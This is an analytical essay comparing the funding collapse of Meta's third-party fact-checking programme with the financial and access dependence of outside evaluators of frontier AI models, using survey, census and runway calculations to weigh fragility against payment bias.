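# What the Funding Collapse of Platform-Backed Fact-Checking Implies for Third-Party AI Oversight

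## How platform-funded fact-checking and outside AI evaluation work

Fact-checking organisations research circulating claims, such as a politician's statistic or a viral photograph, and publish reports on whether they are true. In December 2016 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) began sending suspect posts to these organisations, and from mid-2017 it paid them to check the posts under contract, an arrangement called a platform programme. Meta ended its programme in the United States in 2025 but kept it elsewhere. More recently, the companies that build the most capable AI models (frontier developers) have let outside organisations, called third-party evaluators, test those models and review the developers' safety practices. Evaluators do very different work from fact-checkers, but both examine a large company's product with its cooperation. If the two cases are similar enough, the fact-checkers'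 recent troubles may bear on the evaluators' prospects.

### Fact-checkers and their code

Ryan's *2026 census* (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects in June 2026, working in 116 countries and 70 languages. Their closest equivalent to a professional body is the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), which grew out of meetings that began in London in 2014 and belongs to the Poynter Institute, an American journalism nonprofit. Of the 141 members that answered the survey for the IFCN's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), 61.7% had ten or fewer full-time employees and about three-quarters had budgets under $500,000. Nonprofits made up 60% of these respondents, and most of the rest were for-profit media outlets.

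The International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) publishes no fact checks of its own but certifies organisations against a code. *The commitments of the Code of Principles* lists five commitments: non-partisanship, openness about sources, openness about funding, openness about method, and honest correction of mistakes. An independent assessor tests each applicant against 31 criteria, and an advisory board reviews the result. An applicant must check the key elements of a claim against more than one named source, unless only one is relevant, and must give enough detail for readers to repeat the work. An independent organisation must also list every funder that supplies 5% or more of its revenue. No organisation can join if a state, a party or a politician controls its editorial work. The IFCN certifies how an organisation works and does not rule in advance on whether any particular fact check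 is right.

Certification had commercial value because Facebook required it to join the programme, as Poynter (2018) disclosed in a review of the programme's first two years. In Europe, Meta later also accepted certification by a regional body, the European Fact-Checking Standards Network. The original certifier was not fully independent of Facebook's funding, since its owner, Poynter, also owns PolitiFact, one of Facebook's first partners.

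### From a suspect post to a warning label

Mosseri (2016) announced Facebook's fact-checking program in *Addressing Hoaxes and Fake News*, writing that the company "cannot become arbiters of truth ourselves". A former employee told Popular Information, in *The facts about Facebook's fact-checking program*, that Facebook had considered an in-house team but dropped the idea for fear of accusations of political bias. This account comes from one anonymous source, but it is broadly consistent with Facebook's public reasoning.

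According to Lyons's *Hard Questions* (2018), Facebook's software began the process by looking for signals such as users reporting a story as false or commenting that they didn't believe it. In the United States, it also used a model trained on earlier fact checks. Suspicious posts went into a queue on the fact-checkers' dashboard, and by 2018 fact-checkers could also rate posts they found themselves. The queue was always far longer than they could clear. In 2017, PolitiFact's director saw about 200 flagged stories a day, and his staff of seven got through one or two of them, according to Nieman Lab's *Facebook is paying its fact-checking partners now* (2017). A post could lose some of its audience while it waited, because Meta may temporarily show content lower in users' feeds when its software predicts misinformation.

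A fact-checker chose a post, researched the claim and published an article on its own website. It then entered the article's web address into Meta's interface, which linked the article and a rating to the post. Full Fact, a British charity that joined the program in January 2019, said in its *Frequently asked questions* (2019) that no Facebook employee would see a fact-check before it went live.

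In 2016, Facebook's only response was to flag a story as "disputed" and link to the fact-checker's article, and the story might also appear lower in the feed. Facebook later replaced this with a scale of ratings, which had six levels by 2020. Meta defines the ratings in *Content ratings fact-checkers use* and decides the consequences of each, which it explains in *How fact-checking works*. These rules still govern the programme outside the United States.

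| Rating | What it covers | What Meta does |
|---|---|---|
| False | Claims with no basis in fact, fake quotes, real footage presented as proof of an unrelated event | Adds a notice, cuts distribution sharply, refuses the content in ads and recommendations |
| Altered | Images, audio or video that someone has edited or synthesised in a misleading way | The same as for False |
| Partly False | Some factual errors, or a mix of true and false claims in which the false ones do not predominate | Adds a notice, cuts distribution less, refuses the content in ads and recommendations |
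| Missing Context | Content that implies a false claim without stating it | Adds a notice and refuses the content in ads and recommendations, but generally leaves its distribution in the feed alone |
| Satire | Irony or exaggeration that a reasonable user might take literally | Adds no warning, but attaches the article on Facebook |
| True | No inaccurate or misleading information | Adds no warning, but attaches the article on Facebook |

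Meta's software then looks for identical or nearly identical copies and puts the same notice on them. Meta notifies people who have shared the post and warns those who are about to share it. Under Meta's *Penalties for sharing fact checked content* (2024), accounts that repeatedly post content rated False or Altered face further restrictions for 90 days. All their posts appear lower in the feed, and pages cannot advertise or earn money. A publisher who objects can appeal to the fact-checker. If the fact-checker accepts a correction or changes the rating, Meta lifts the penalty.

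Fact-checkers do not remove anything at any point in this sequence. The post stays up, and users can still share it. Meta does delete posts that break its own content rules, but *What is Facebook’s Third-Party Fact Checking Programme?*, by the Northern Irish organisation FactCheckNI, explains that fact-checkers have no say in that. The point became contentious in January 2025, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of "censorship" while announcing the end of the American programme. Poynter's president, Neil Brown, replied that fact-checkers "never censored anything" and that "Meta always held the cards", as Catalanello and Sanders (2025) reported for PolitiFact.

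Brown was right about removal, but a False rating still had serious consequences for whoever had posted the content. By Facebook's own figure, it cut future views by more than 80% on average. Ratings often came late, though. The average delay was three days, according to a leaked company email cited by Poynter, and Popular Information found that PolitiFact completed only nine of its 54 Facebook checks in January 2020 within 24 hours of the post going up.

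### Who set the scope, and who paid

Fact-checkers chose their own verdicts, but Meta decided which posts they could rate. It excluded opinion, as well as posts and ads by politicians. Its stated reason for exempting politicians, quoted in Poynter (2022), was that political speech already gets more scrutiny than any other kind, at least in mature democracies with a free press. When Donald Trump declared his candidacy in November 2022, Meta confirmed in an internal memo that the exemption covered him. Fact-checkers could still write about politicians on their own sites, and many did, but Meta would not attach those articles to the politicians' posts or pay for them.

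Facebook's power over the scope of fact-checking extended to reposts by people outside politics, as a case from the 2019 British general election shows. The Conservative Party had edited footage of Keir Starmer, a senior Labour politician, so that he seemed unable to answer a question about Brexit. Full Fact accepted that the party's own post was exempt, but rated copies reposted by people outside politics. Facebook told it to remove those ratings (Tobitt, 2020, *Facebook told Full Fact to remove fact-check ratings on doctored video*). Full Fact kept its article online but deleted the lines that gave the Facebook rating. Meta's assurance that it "does not make changes to ratings" remained literally true, because the company had ruled the posts out of scope and left the charity to delete the ratings.

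Facebook's payments started late but became important. FactCheck.org, another of the first partners, received nothing until mid-2017. By April 2019, when BBC's *Matter of fact-checkers* described the contracts, Facebook was paying a fixed fee of about $800 per article in the United States and roughly a quarter of that in the developing world. It had also just introduced a monthly cap, typically 40 articles per organisation. An American organisation that reached that cap every month would have earned about $384,000 a year. Facebook maintained that the cap matched what its partners could do and that they rarely reached it. Some partners disagreed, and one editor described holding back finished work until the next month to avoid doing it unpaid. The contracts also included non-disclosure agreements, which is one reason the public figures are incomplete.

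Fact-checkers could write about anything they liked, but Meta paid only for articles that it could link to specific posts on its own services, according to *How Meta’s fact-checking program works* (2025). The Dhaka Tribune published this guide by the news agency AFP, itself a partner in the program.

A few organisations disclosed what they received. FactCheck.org took in $188,881 in the 2018 fiscal year, and Lead Stories, a small American outlet that worked almost exclusively on Facebook content, took in $359,000 in 2019. Popular Information extrapolated from figures like these to about $2 million for the whole American programme in 2019, which can only be a rough guess, since it assumes that the other partners earned similar amounts. For Facebook, with revenue of $71 billion that year, the sum was trivial. For an organisation with a handful of staff it could be most of the budget. By January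 2025 Meta was funding more than 90 organisations working in over 60 languages, according to Michigan Public's *Meta built a global fact-checking operation. Will it survive?*

### What outside evaluators of AI do

The terms for outside checks on AI are not yet settled, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines three of them. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. Verification means confirming that a specific claim is true, such as how much computing power went into training. An audit is a systematic examination of a company's records, technology and claims that ends in a conclusion about whether the claims are accurate or the company meets a given standard. An auditor is therefore a third-party evaluator who applies a stated standard and has a duty to report the result.

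The most familiar of these jobs is testing a model before its release. The evaluator gives the model tasks that would reveal a dangerous ability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, or tries to get around the safeguards meant to block such help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes two approaches. An evaluator can re-run the developer's own tests, which may expose scoring errors or results that change substantially when a prompt is slightly reworded. Or it can use its own methods, which may reveal problems the developer didn't think to look for.

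Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested AI models and found safety problems that the developers fixed before release, according to Brundage and colleagues. Brundage and colleagues argue for more auditing, and the many contributors to their paper include people who work at evaluators, so they have some stake in showing that outside testing helps. But the developers' fixes are fairly solid evidence that the testers found real problems.

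An evaluator can also review a company's risk report, the document in which the company argues that a model is safe enough to use or release. The reviewer checks whether the test results support the conclusion, which can be done without access to the model. A quiz about pathogens, for example, might measure general knowledge of microbiology and reveal little about whether a model could help build a weapon. Or a company might treat its failure to find a danger as proof that there is none. A reviewer who sees only documents learns how the safeguards should work but may miss how they behave in practice.

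Auditing a company against its safety framework is the most demanding job for an outside evaluator. A safety framework is a developer's own policy on which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what precautions it will take if it finds them. To check whether the company follows it, an auditor needs access to the model and internal records, as well as interviews with staff. Brundage and colleagues grade such audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company, while at the fourth it could rule out significant deception. In January 2026 they placed the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible.

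Outside AI evaluators include nonprofits, specialist firms and government institutes. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures what AI agents can do unaided and, more recently, whether they might take actions that no human intended. It is funded by donations and has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Amazon and Meta. Specialist firms sell expertise that a developer may lack in-house, in fields such as cybersecurity or biology. Among the government institutes, Britain's is a leading example. The field is small, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that few organisations can do the work rigorously and securely.

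Most of these arrangements rest on agreements that the developer chose to enter, and outsiders rarely see the terms. Meta's fact-checkers had agreements too, but these did not stop the company from changing its mind. Lead Stories signed a new contract with Meta for 2025, and two weeks later its staff learned that the American programme was over. The programme continues elsewhere for now, though Meta has been testing Community Notes, a system of user-written corrections, as a possible replacement in 16 Latin American countries, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026).

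## The argument from fact-checking to AI, and the kinds of dependence in it

Getting from Meta's exit from its American programme to a lesson about AI evaluators takes more steps than it seems to. Set out in full, the argument has five premises (the wording is a reconstruction, not any one advocate's):

1. Fact-checkers came to rely on a few payers who were free to leave.
2. That reliance explains the damage when the payers left.
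3. AI evaluators rely on a few parties who are free to leave, for money or for access.
4. Little obliges those parties to stay.
5. Other ways of supporting independent checks have lasted, and could carry AI oversight.

If all five hold, outside checks on AI could suffer as fact-checking did, and evaluators should find sturdier support before a large backer leaves.

Premise 2 is a causal claim, and the order of events doesn't establish it. Fact-checkers relied on Meta and suffered when it withdrew, but they also faced political attacks over the same period, and an organisation with ten small funders might have suffered too. If the premise is false, AI evaluators could still be badly exposed, but fact-checking wouldn't be evidence of that.

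Premise 3 is easy to satisfy because of its "or". An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still need their models, and one funded by grants may have very few donors. Evaluators generally combine philanthropy with payments from developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, and Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls the philanthropic part "unpredictable and insufficient". But the "or" also weakens the analogy. Meta took away money and the labels that carried articles to readers, so its exit is weak evidence of what happens when a company takes away access to the thing being examined.

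The developers' own policies are fairly good evidence for premise 4. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's promise of outside evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's "when available and feasible". In September 2026 the chief executives of both companies went further and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. OpenAI signed its first such agreements in November, with four organisations that it names in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. NPR reported that the terms appeared much more restrictive than the promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), agreed that they fell short but welcomed them anyway because "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything",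 which is also a fair statement of premise 4.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, argue more generally that outside testing of AI currently depends on the goodwill of a few leading developers. All four belong to a foundation for independent AI evaluation, so they may gain if governments replace goodwill with rules, but the companies' own wording supports their claim. This may soon change, as Illinois, for one, will require yearly audits of large developers from 2028.

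Premise 5 turns the argument from a warning into a recommendation. Someone could accept all the earlier premises and still reply that voluntary support, however shaky, is the best available. The premise also contains two separate claims, because an arrangement can fund one industry's checks for decades and still suit AI badly.

### What a checker can depend on a company for

Revenue dependence is reliance on one payer, or a few, for so much income that their departure would threaten the organisation. The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center is a clear example, because Meta's programme was its primary source of revenue, as Francisco (2026) reported in *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts*. The threat depends on an organisation's reserves as well as the payer's share of its income. A checker that gets half its income from one company but has three years' spending in the bank is not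 dependent, while one that gets a fifth and lives month to month may be.

Access dependence means needing a company's permission to examine the models or data, or talk to the staff, that a check requires. Fact-checkers had little of this dependence because viral posts are public and the evidence about them usually comes from elsewhere, such as a hospital, a statistics office or the person who took the photograph. Meta's queue saved them time, but they could research a claim without it. AI evaluators can test a released model as any customer can, but they need the developer's permission to examine unreleased models, training records and logs of what the company's AI agents do internally.

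*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, which Transluce published in November 2026, shows that the two kinds of dependence can occur separately. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and one of the four organisations that signed with OpenAI, takes no payment for the pilot. Yet OpenAI covers the cost of computing power, must approve each member of Transluce's team, and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will therefore have no fee to lose, but it can't do this particular job without OpenAI's consent. It plans to report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, which would at least let readers judge how much the dependence mattered.

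A checker can also depend on a company for reach, when the company controls whether findings get to the people who need them. Fact-checkers depended heavily on Meta for this. A notice on a post put their article in front of someone about to share it, while the same article on their own site reached only people who came looking. For AI evaluators, the main obstacle is often getting permission to publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its contracts, which require evaluators to get written approval before publishing research from the work. They also treat anything an evaluator discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. Transluce got better terms a year later. It has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results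 about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Overseers can also depend on a company to act on their findings. A fact-checker could rate a post False, but only Meta could show it to fewer people. It was hard for outsiders to establish whether Meta did so, and with what effect. According to notes on a conference paper at snurb.info, Meta claimed that debunking reduced the reach of posts but gave no data that outsiders could validate. Facebook's figure of an 80% cut in future views has the same weakness. AI evaluators depend at least as much on developers to act. They can show that a safeguard fails, but the developer has to repair it or hold the model back. Changing who pays the evaluator would not alter that, though a law might.

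*The Art of the (Platform) Deal*, an article on Meta's exit, notes that fact-checkers also stood to lose legitimacy. Meta's partnership had lent them some authority. When Zuckerberg ended it in the United States, he called the fact-checkers "too politically biased" and said that they had "destroyed more trust than they've created", in remarks quoted in the Reuters Institute's *Amid war, vicious attacks and political turmoil, global fact-checkers fear the impact*. A departing company can damage a fact-checker's reputation as well as its budget, making it harder to find new funding.

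### Fragility and payment bias

Dependence can do two kinds of harm. Fragility is the risk that a checker shrinks or closes when a supporter leaves, and payment bias is the risk that it softens its findings to keep one. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It argues that independent evaluation requires free judgement, the ability to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity, and notes that an evaluator may publish freely while relying on precarious resources.

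Two imaginary payers show how separate the harms can be. Suppose one of them, the coin-tosser, funds a checker in full. It never reads a draft or suggests a subject, and it tosses a coin each morning to decide whether to continue. The checker knows that no finding can change the odds, so it has no reason to soften anything. Its reports deserve as much trust as its methods do, but it may have to close tomorrow.

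The other payer, the meddler, has signed an unbreakable contract to pay for twenty years. It removes subjects from the checker's list, demands to see drafts and disputes wording with the director. The checker will survive, but its reports may not be worth much. With its money guaranteed, the checker has no obvious need to please anyone. The meddling has to work through something else the payer controls, such as permission to see data, approval of publications or the prospect of a new contract when this one ends. Guaranteed money therefore removes only the threat of losing that money, and other pressures can remain. Brundage and colleagues note that assessors need a good relationship with a developer to see its future models, and may feel an unspoken pressure to avoid findings that would put this access at risk.

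Reserves and long notice would help a checker whose funder decides by coin toss whether to keep funding it, while editorial control would help one whose funder meddles in its work. Neither remedy would address the other problem.

Meta was closer to the coin-tosser. *When politicians make claims, we are journalists* (Gonzalez, Mota and Stremlau, 2026) reports interviews with 20 fact-checkers in the European Union, who described Meta as a vital source of funds. One said that Meta suggested posts but did not decide what they checked, and another had never had a request from Meta to take anything down. Fact-checkers have a professional interest in being seen as independent, and Full Fact's experience in 2019 was different, at least on scope. But nothing in the interviews suggests that Meta pressed partners over individual verdicts. It did, however, withhold assurance about the future. In January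 2025 Meta had "no immediate plan" to end the programme outside the United States, the Financial Times reported, and partners elsewhere were already preparing for it to end.

How far the comparison with a coin holds depends on why Meta left. Zuckerberg's stated reason was bias. If he meant it, Meta left because of the fact-checkers' findings, and every remaining partner now has reason to fear losing its contract over its verdicts. *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* interprets the decision as a bargain, in which Meta gave up fact-checking to win favour with right-wing politicians and head off regulation. In that case, milder verdicts might not have saved the fact-checkers' contracts. The timing, as a new administration took office, favours the second explanation, although outsiders can't verify Meta's motive and both explanations may be partly true. Meta's exit is a warning about fragility under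 either explanation, but about payment bias only under the first.

### Checking a company's users and checking the company

The main difference between the two cases is that Meta paid for checks on its users' posts, while a developer that pays an evaluator is paying for a check on itself. The risk this most clearly raises is payment bias. Meta had no obvious stake in whether a particular photograph of a flood was genuine, but a developer has a large stake in whether a report finds that its new model could help someone build a weapon, because that finding could delay a launch or give a regulator grounds to act. An evaluator that hopes for another contract can infer, without being told, that the developer wants a favorable report.

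Where Meta did have its own interests to protect, it used its control over what fact-checkers could check, most visibly by exempting politicians. One interviewee complained to Gonzalez and colleagues that users with small audiences could be checked while politicians could spread disinformation without risking a sanction. AI developers also try to influence what outsiders examine. In September 2026 OpenAI published four areas and seven principles that it wanted outside assessors to follow, including time to fix problems before publication, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. Such a delay is reasonable because a report on an unrepaired security hole is useful to attackers. But if an AI company wrote an exemption like Meta's, it would shield the company itself rather than politicians.

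OpenAI says it offers payment to all its outside assessors, some of whom decline, and never makes payment contingent on results. That rules out paying for a favorable result, but assessors may still hope for repeat business. The same hope was enough to distort credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies that rated their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another, as Kalkar and colleagues recount. An evaluator such as METR, which is funded by donations, avoids this financial pressure but still needs developers to give it access.

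The effect on fragility is harder to judge. A developer that dislikes a report about itself has a motive to end the relationship, and no single fact check gave Meta such a motive. But the developer also has a reason to keep paying. Customers and governments may believe a statement about its safety because someone else made it, and the developer can't produce such a statement itself.

Meta once had a similar reason to pay fact-checkers. A European fact-checker told Gonzalez and colleagues that the company was "trying to buy some positive PR in the field". If *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* is right, that PR lost its value in the United States once the politicians Meta wanted to please turned against fact-checking. The wish for credibility may keep an AI developer paying too, but only as long as the people it wants to impress think well of the checker.

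For these reasons, the fact-checkers' experience is decent evidence about how fragile company funding is, but poor evidence about whether it biases the work it pays for. Even if Meta had never interfered with the fact-checkers, it would not follow that an AI developer would tolerate unfavorable findings about itself.

### How long the money lasts

To see what makes a checker fragile, suppose an evaluator spends 10m a year, in any currency, and earns the same amount, with 4.5m from each of two large payers and 1m from a third. It has 2m in reserve. The numbers are imaginary, but a payer with a 45% share is plausible, given that the Mongolian centre got most of its revenue from Meta.

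A common measure of concentration is the sum of the squares of each payer's share of income, which here is 0.45² + 0.45² + 0.1² = 0.415. A single payer would give 1, and many tiny ones almost 0. The runway is how long the organisation can keep up its present spending after losing income, which is the reserve divided by the yearly shortfall. If one large payer leaves, the shortfall is 4.5m a year, so the 2m reserve lasts 2 ÷ 4.5 = 0.44 years, or 5.3 months.

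| Income | Concentration | Event | Yearly shortfall | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5m + 4.5m + 1m | 0.415 | One large payer leaves | 4.5m | 5.3 months |
| 4.5m + 4.5m + 1m | 0.415 | Both large payers leave together | 9m | 2.7 months |
| 4.5m + 4.5m + 1m | 0.415 | One large payer leaves after twelve months' paid notice | 4.5m, from the second year | 17.3 months |
| Four payers of 2.5m | 0.25 | One payer leaves | 2.5m | 9.6 months |
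| Four payers of 2.5m | 0.25 | Two payers leave together | 5m | 4.8 months |

Spreading the income over four equal payers nearly doubles the runway if they leave one at a time. If two leave together, the evaluator has 4.8 months, less than an evaluator with concentrated income has after losing a single large payer. The concentration measure misses this risk because it covers only how the income is divided, not whether the payers are likely to leave together.

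If every payer has the same chance, p, of leaving in a given year, the expected loss is p × 10m, however the income is divided. Concentration affects only how widely the actual loss varies around that average. The variance of the share of income lost is p(1 − p) × [H + r(1 − H)], where H is the concentration and r is the correlation between any two payers' departures, from 0 when they are unrelated to 1 when all the payers stay or go together. With r at 0, the part in square brackets is 0.415 for the more concentrated evaluator and 0.25 for the four-payer evaluator, which is a good deal safer. With r at 0.5, the figures are about 0.71 and 0.63. With r at 1, both are 1, and the extra payers provide no protection.

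Departures could well be linked in AI, because a handful of developers compete for the same customers and answer to the same governments. If one drops outside testing to save time, its rivals may not want to go on bearing the delay alone, and a political turn that makes safety work unpopular would affect them all at once. The proposal at Tech Policy Press for developers to pay into a common fund would make the link between each company and its checker less direct, which should help reduce payment bias. But if contributions are voluntary, the fund would be as exposed to linked departures as the four-payer evaluator.

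Twelve months' paid notice from one large payer is worth 4.5m, more than twice the evaluator's reserve, and extends the runway from 5.3 months to 17.3. Notice also helps when departures are linked. If both large payers leave at once but each gives a year's notice, the evaluator has 14.7 months instead of 2.7. Anyone negotiating for an evaluator might therefore do better to ask an existing payer for a longer notice period than to look for a third or fourth payer in the same industry. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar protection in law, with companies paying in advance and a fund holding enough in reserve. Meta's American partners had little warning, and *The Art of the (Platform) Deal* describes the announcement as abrupt.

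The calculation holds costs constant, but a sensible director would cut them. If the concentrated evaluator cut its spending by 2m, a fifth of its budget, on the day a large payer left, its runway would rise from 5.3 months to 9.6. Some costs would fall anyway, because a checker that loses a contract no longer has to do the work. The calculation also leaves out any new income. In other ways it is too optimistic, because donors often tie grants to a project, so part of a reserve may be unavailable for salaries, and the best staff may leave well before the money runs out.

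Payment bias doesn't appear in it either. A payer who must give a year's notice can still interfere during that year. Access is also missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes an agreement for six Apollo staff to work inside OpenAI for four months, and Transluce has a six-week arrangement with OpenAI. More money would not extend either arrangement unless OpenAI agreed.

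## How much fact-checkers lost when platform money shrank

Nobody outside Meta knows how much money fact-checkers lost. Meta (2022) said in April 2022 that it had contributed more than $100 million to fact-checking since 2016. That is roughly $19 million a year, but it includes sponsorships, fellowships and grants as well as payments for fact checks. Meta did not answer a request for a newer total in January 2025, according to Fox News' *Meta fact-checkers set to lose revenue, may shut down after Zuckerberg’s pivot*.

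The best remaining evidence is a yearly census of fact-checking projects and a yearly survey of fact-checkers about their finances. The two seem at first to conflict. In June 2026 the census total was only 6% below its peak, but 76% of organisations in the survey called themselves vulnerable or in crisis.

### Growth before the cuts

Ryan compiles the census for the Duke Reporters' Lab, a journalism research centre at Duke University in North Carolina. The number of active projects rose from 110 in 2014 to about 180 at the end of 2016, just as Facebook's programme was starting. The fastest growth came in 2019, with a net gain of 79, and the total peaked at 464 in 2024. (The Lab adds older projects as it discovers them, so its figures for past years change slightly between editions.)

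Facebook's money can't have caused all of this growth, because the number of projects was already rising quickly before Facebook paid any fact-checkers. The growth also ended while Meta was still paying them. The *2025 census* (Ryan, 2025) counted 17 openings and 19 closures in 2023, then 13 of each in 2024.

Meta had more than 80 partners in July 2022, according to Meta's *Expanding Our Third-Party Fact Checking Program in India* (2022), and 11 of them were in India, more than in any other country. By January 2025 it had more than 90. Ryan found nearly 160 projects on Meta's list at about that time. This count is probably higher because an organisation such as AFP can run separate projects in several countries. Those projects made up about a third of the world's active projects. The other two-thirds had no contract with Meta to lose, which largely explains why the census total has held up.

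### How many relied on Meta

Premise 1, that fact-checkers came to rely on a few payers who were free to leave, is true of a large minority of them. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2024* (2025), almost exactly half of the organisations in Meta's programme said they got at least 50% of their 2024 income from Meta, and about one in ten said they got at least 95%. If the same held for the 160 projects on Meta's list, about 80 of them, or a little under a fifth of the field, got at least half their income from Meta. This estimate is probably too high, since it counts each of a large news agency's projects separately.

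Fact-checkers already relied on Meta before 2024. Dubawa's *Meta remains biggest funder of fact-checking organisations globally* reported that an earlier IFCN survey had put Meta's contribution at 45.2% of fact-checkers' income.

Meta was free to leave its fact-checking partnerships. When it ended the American programme, it assured its Indian partners that their 2025 contracts were unaffected, but it could terminate those contracts with one month's notice, according to the Hindustan Times. The Journal (2025), Meta's partner in Ireland, learned of the American decision from an email on the day, with no earlier warning. It supposed in an editorial that the ten American partners had found out from news alerts when they woke up.

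More organisations relied on a single source of income than relied on Meta. In the survey for 2025, 56.9% of organisations got at least half their income from their largest source, and only 10.9% had no source that provided more than 24%. But "source" may not always have meant a single payer. Elsewhere in the survey, "grants" is one category of income, so an organisation with five donors may have answered as if it had one.

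### What the survey found for 2025

The International Fact-Checking Network surveyed its members again in February 2026, and 141 organisations in 71 countries responded. Their answers were much gloomier than a year earlier.

| Share of organisations, unless stated | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Income fell | 15.6% | 45.3% |
| Cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
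| Took part in Meta's programme | 61.4% | 56.2% |
| Took part in TikTok's programme | 12.9% | 14.6% |
| Budget of $500,000 to $999,999 | 17.0% | 8.5% |
| Budget of $1 million or more | 11.3% | 17.0% |
| Average share of income from Meta | 45.5% | 34.3% |
| Average share of income from TikTok | 11.9% | 5.1% |
| Average share of income from grants | 45.3% | 46.2% |

The rows on income and staff are the strongest evidence of damage, since a director is unlikely to be mistaken about whether income fell or people lost their jobs. The share of organisations with falling income roughly tripled, and the share cutting staff rose by a factor of about two and a half. Only 18.2% lost an agreement with a platform in 2025, so lost contracts can't account for all the lost income. Lower fees on surviving contracts and cuts in American aid may account for some of it.

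The 76% figure is weaker evidence of loss than it sounds. It combines the 67.2% of organisations that called themselves vulnerable with the 8.8% (only 12 organisations) that said they were in crisis. "Vulnerable" meant still operating but with a structural weakness, such as a single funder, short grants or thin reserves. "Crisis" meant an immediate emergency, such as trouble meeting payroll or possible closure within six months.

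The IFCN had never asked this question before, so nobody knows how many would have chosen "vulnerable" in 2024. The share naming funding as a top challenge barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%. Fact-checkers were worried about money well before most of them lost any, and many of the 76% may have been describing a long-standing weakness.

### Why Meta's falling share is hard to interpret

The drop in Meta's average share of fact-checkers' income, from 45.5% to 34.3%, looks like the most direct measure of what they lost. Suppose a typical organisation had an income of 100 in 2024, with 45.5 from Meta and 54.5 from other sources. If the other income stayed the same, Meta's payments would have to fall to about 28.5 to reach the 34.3% share, a cut of 37% in Meta's money and 17% in total income.

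But the averages for the two years are probably not comparable. Each organisation's shares must add up to 100%, so the averages across all organisations should too. The published averages add up to about 172% for 2024 and 128% for 2025, most likely because each average leaves out some of the organisations that received nothing from that source. Suppose one fact-checker is funded entirely by Meta and another entirely by grants. Each source supplies an average of 50% across the two. If each average includes only the organisation that uses the source, both averages are 100% and the total is 200%.

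TikTok's 11.9% for 2024 is almost certainly an average among participants only. Just 12.9% of organisations were in its programme, so an average of 11.9% across all organisations would mean that participants got about 92% of their income from TikTok, yet most of them also worked for Meta. Ryan likewise reads Meta's 45% as an average among participants only. The averages for 2025 add up to something closer to 100%, so they apparently include more organisations that received nothing. That would lower Meta's average even if the company had paid every partner the same as before.

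The survey also asked participants to choose a range for Meta's share of their income, which allows a rough check. If every organisation was at the midpoint of its range, Meta supplied about 51% of the average participant's income in 2024 and 49% in 2025, excluding those who were unsure. The proportion getting more than half their income from Meta fell somewhat more, from about half in 2024 to 37.7% of the 85 organisations that answered for 2025, or 43% excluding the unsure.

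So organisations that stayed in the programme still depended heavily on it, and much of the apparent 11-point fall may come from the method of averaging. Meta may still have paid them less, because its share of an organisation's income stays the same if its payments and the organisation's other income fall at the same rate.

The averages aren't weighted by size either. An organisation with a budget of $20,000 counts as much as one with $2 million, so even comparable averages wouldn't give the share of the field's total income that came from Meta.

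Closed organisations don't answer surveys, so the results look better than the reality. The respondents also change from year to year. The number with budgets of $1 million or more rose from 16 to 24, while the number in the range just below fell from 24 to 12. Some organisations may have grown out of the lower range, but others may have shrunk, closed or not replied. The share with more than 30 full-time employees also doubled, to 15.6%, in a year when more organisations cut staff than hired. A change in who answered probably explains at least part of these increases, so the larger budgets are poor evidence that big fact-checkers prospered.

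### What the census adds

The census avoids some of these problems because it includes projects that never joined the IFCN and records closures directly. More than 30 projects closed in 2025 and only ten opened, the first time in the Lab's records that closures outnumbered openings three to one. The total fell to 441 by the end of the year and to 437 by June 2026. Jacobson (2026), in *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience*, called the losses "incremental" and pointed out that the total is still above the 419 projects of 2020.

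About 7% of projects closed in 2025, compared with roughly 3% the year before. The 2025 figure is close to the 8.3% of fact-checkers in the IFCN survey for 2024 who thought they might have to shut down because of Meta's decision. They answered in the weeks after Zuckerberg's announcement (Poynter, 2025), when pessimism was probably at its height. The comparison is loose because the census covers a much wider group and includes closures that had nothing to do with Meta.

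The United States, the only country where Meta had ended its programme altogether, went from 65 projects to 61, a loss of 6% compared with 5% worldwide. Africa, Asia, Europe and South America each lost a few. If Meta's exit had closed most of its former partners, the American total should have fallen much further, though having only ten partners limited the possible drop.

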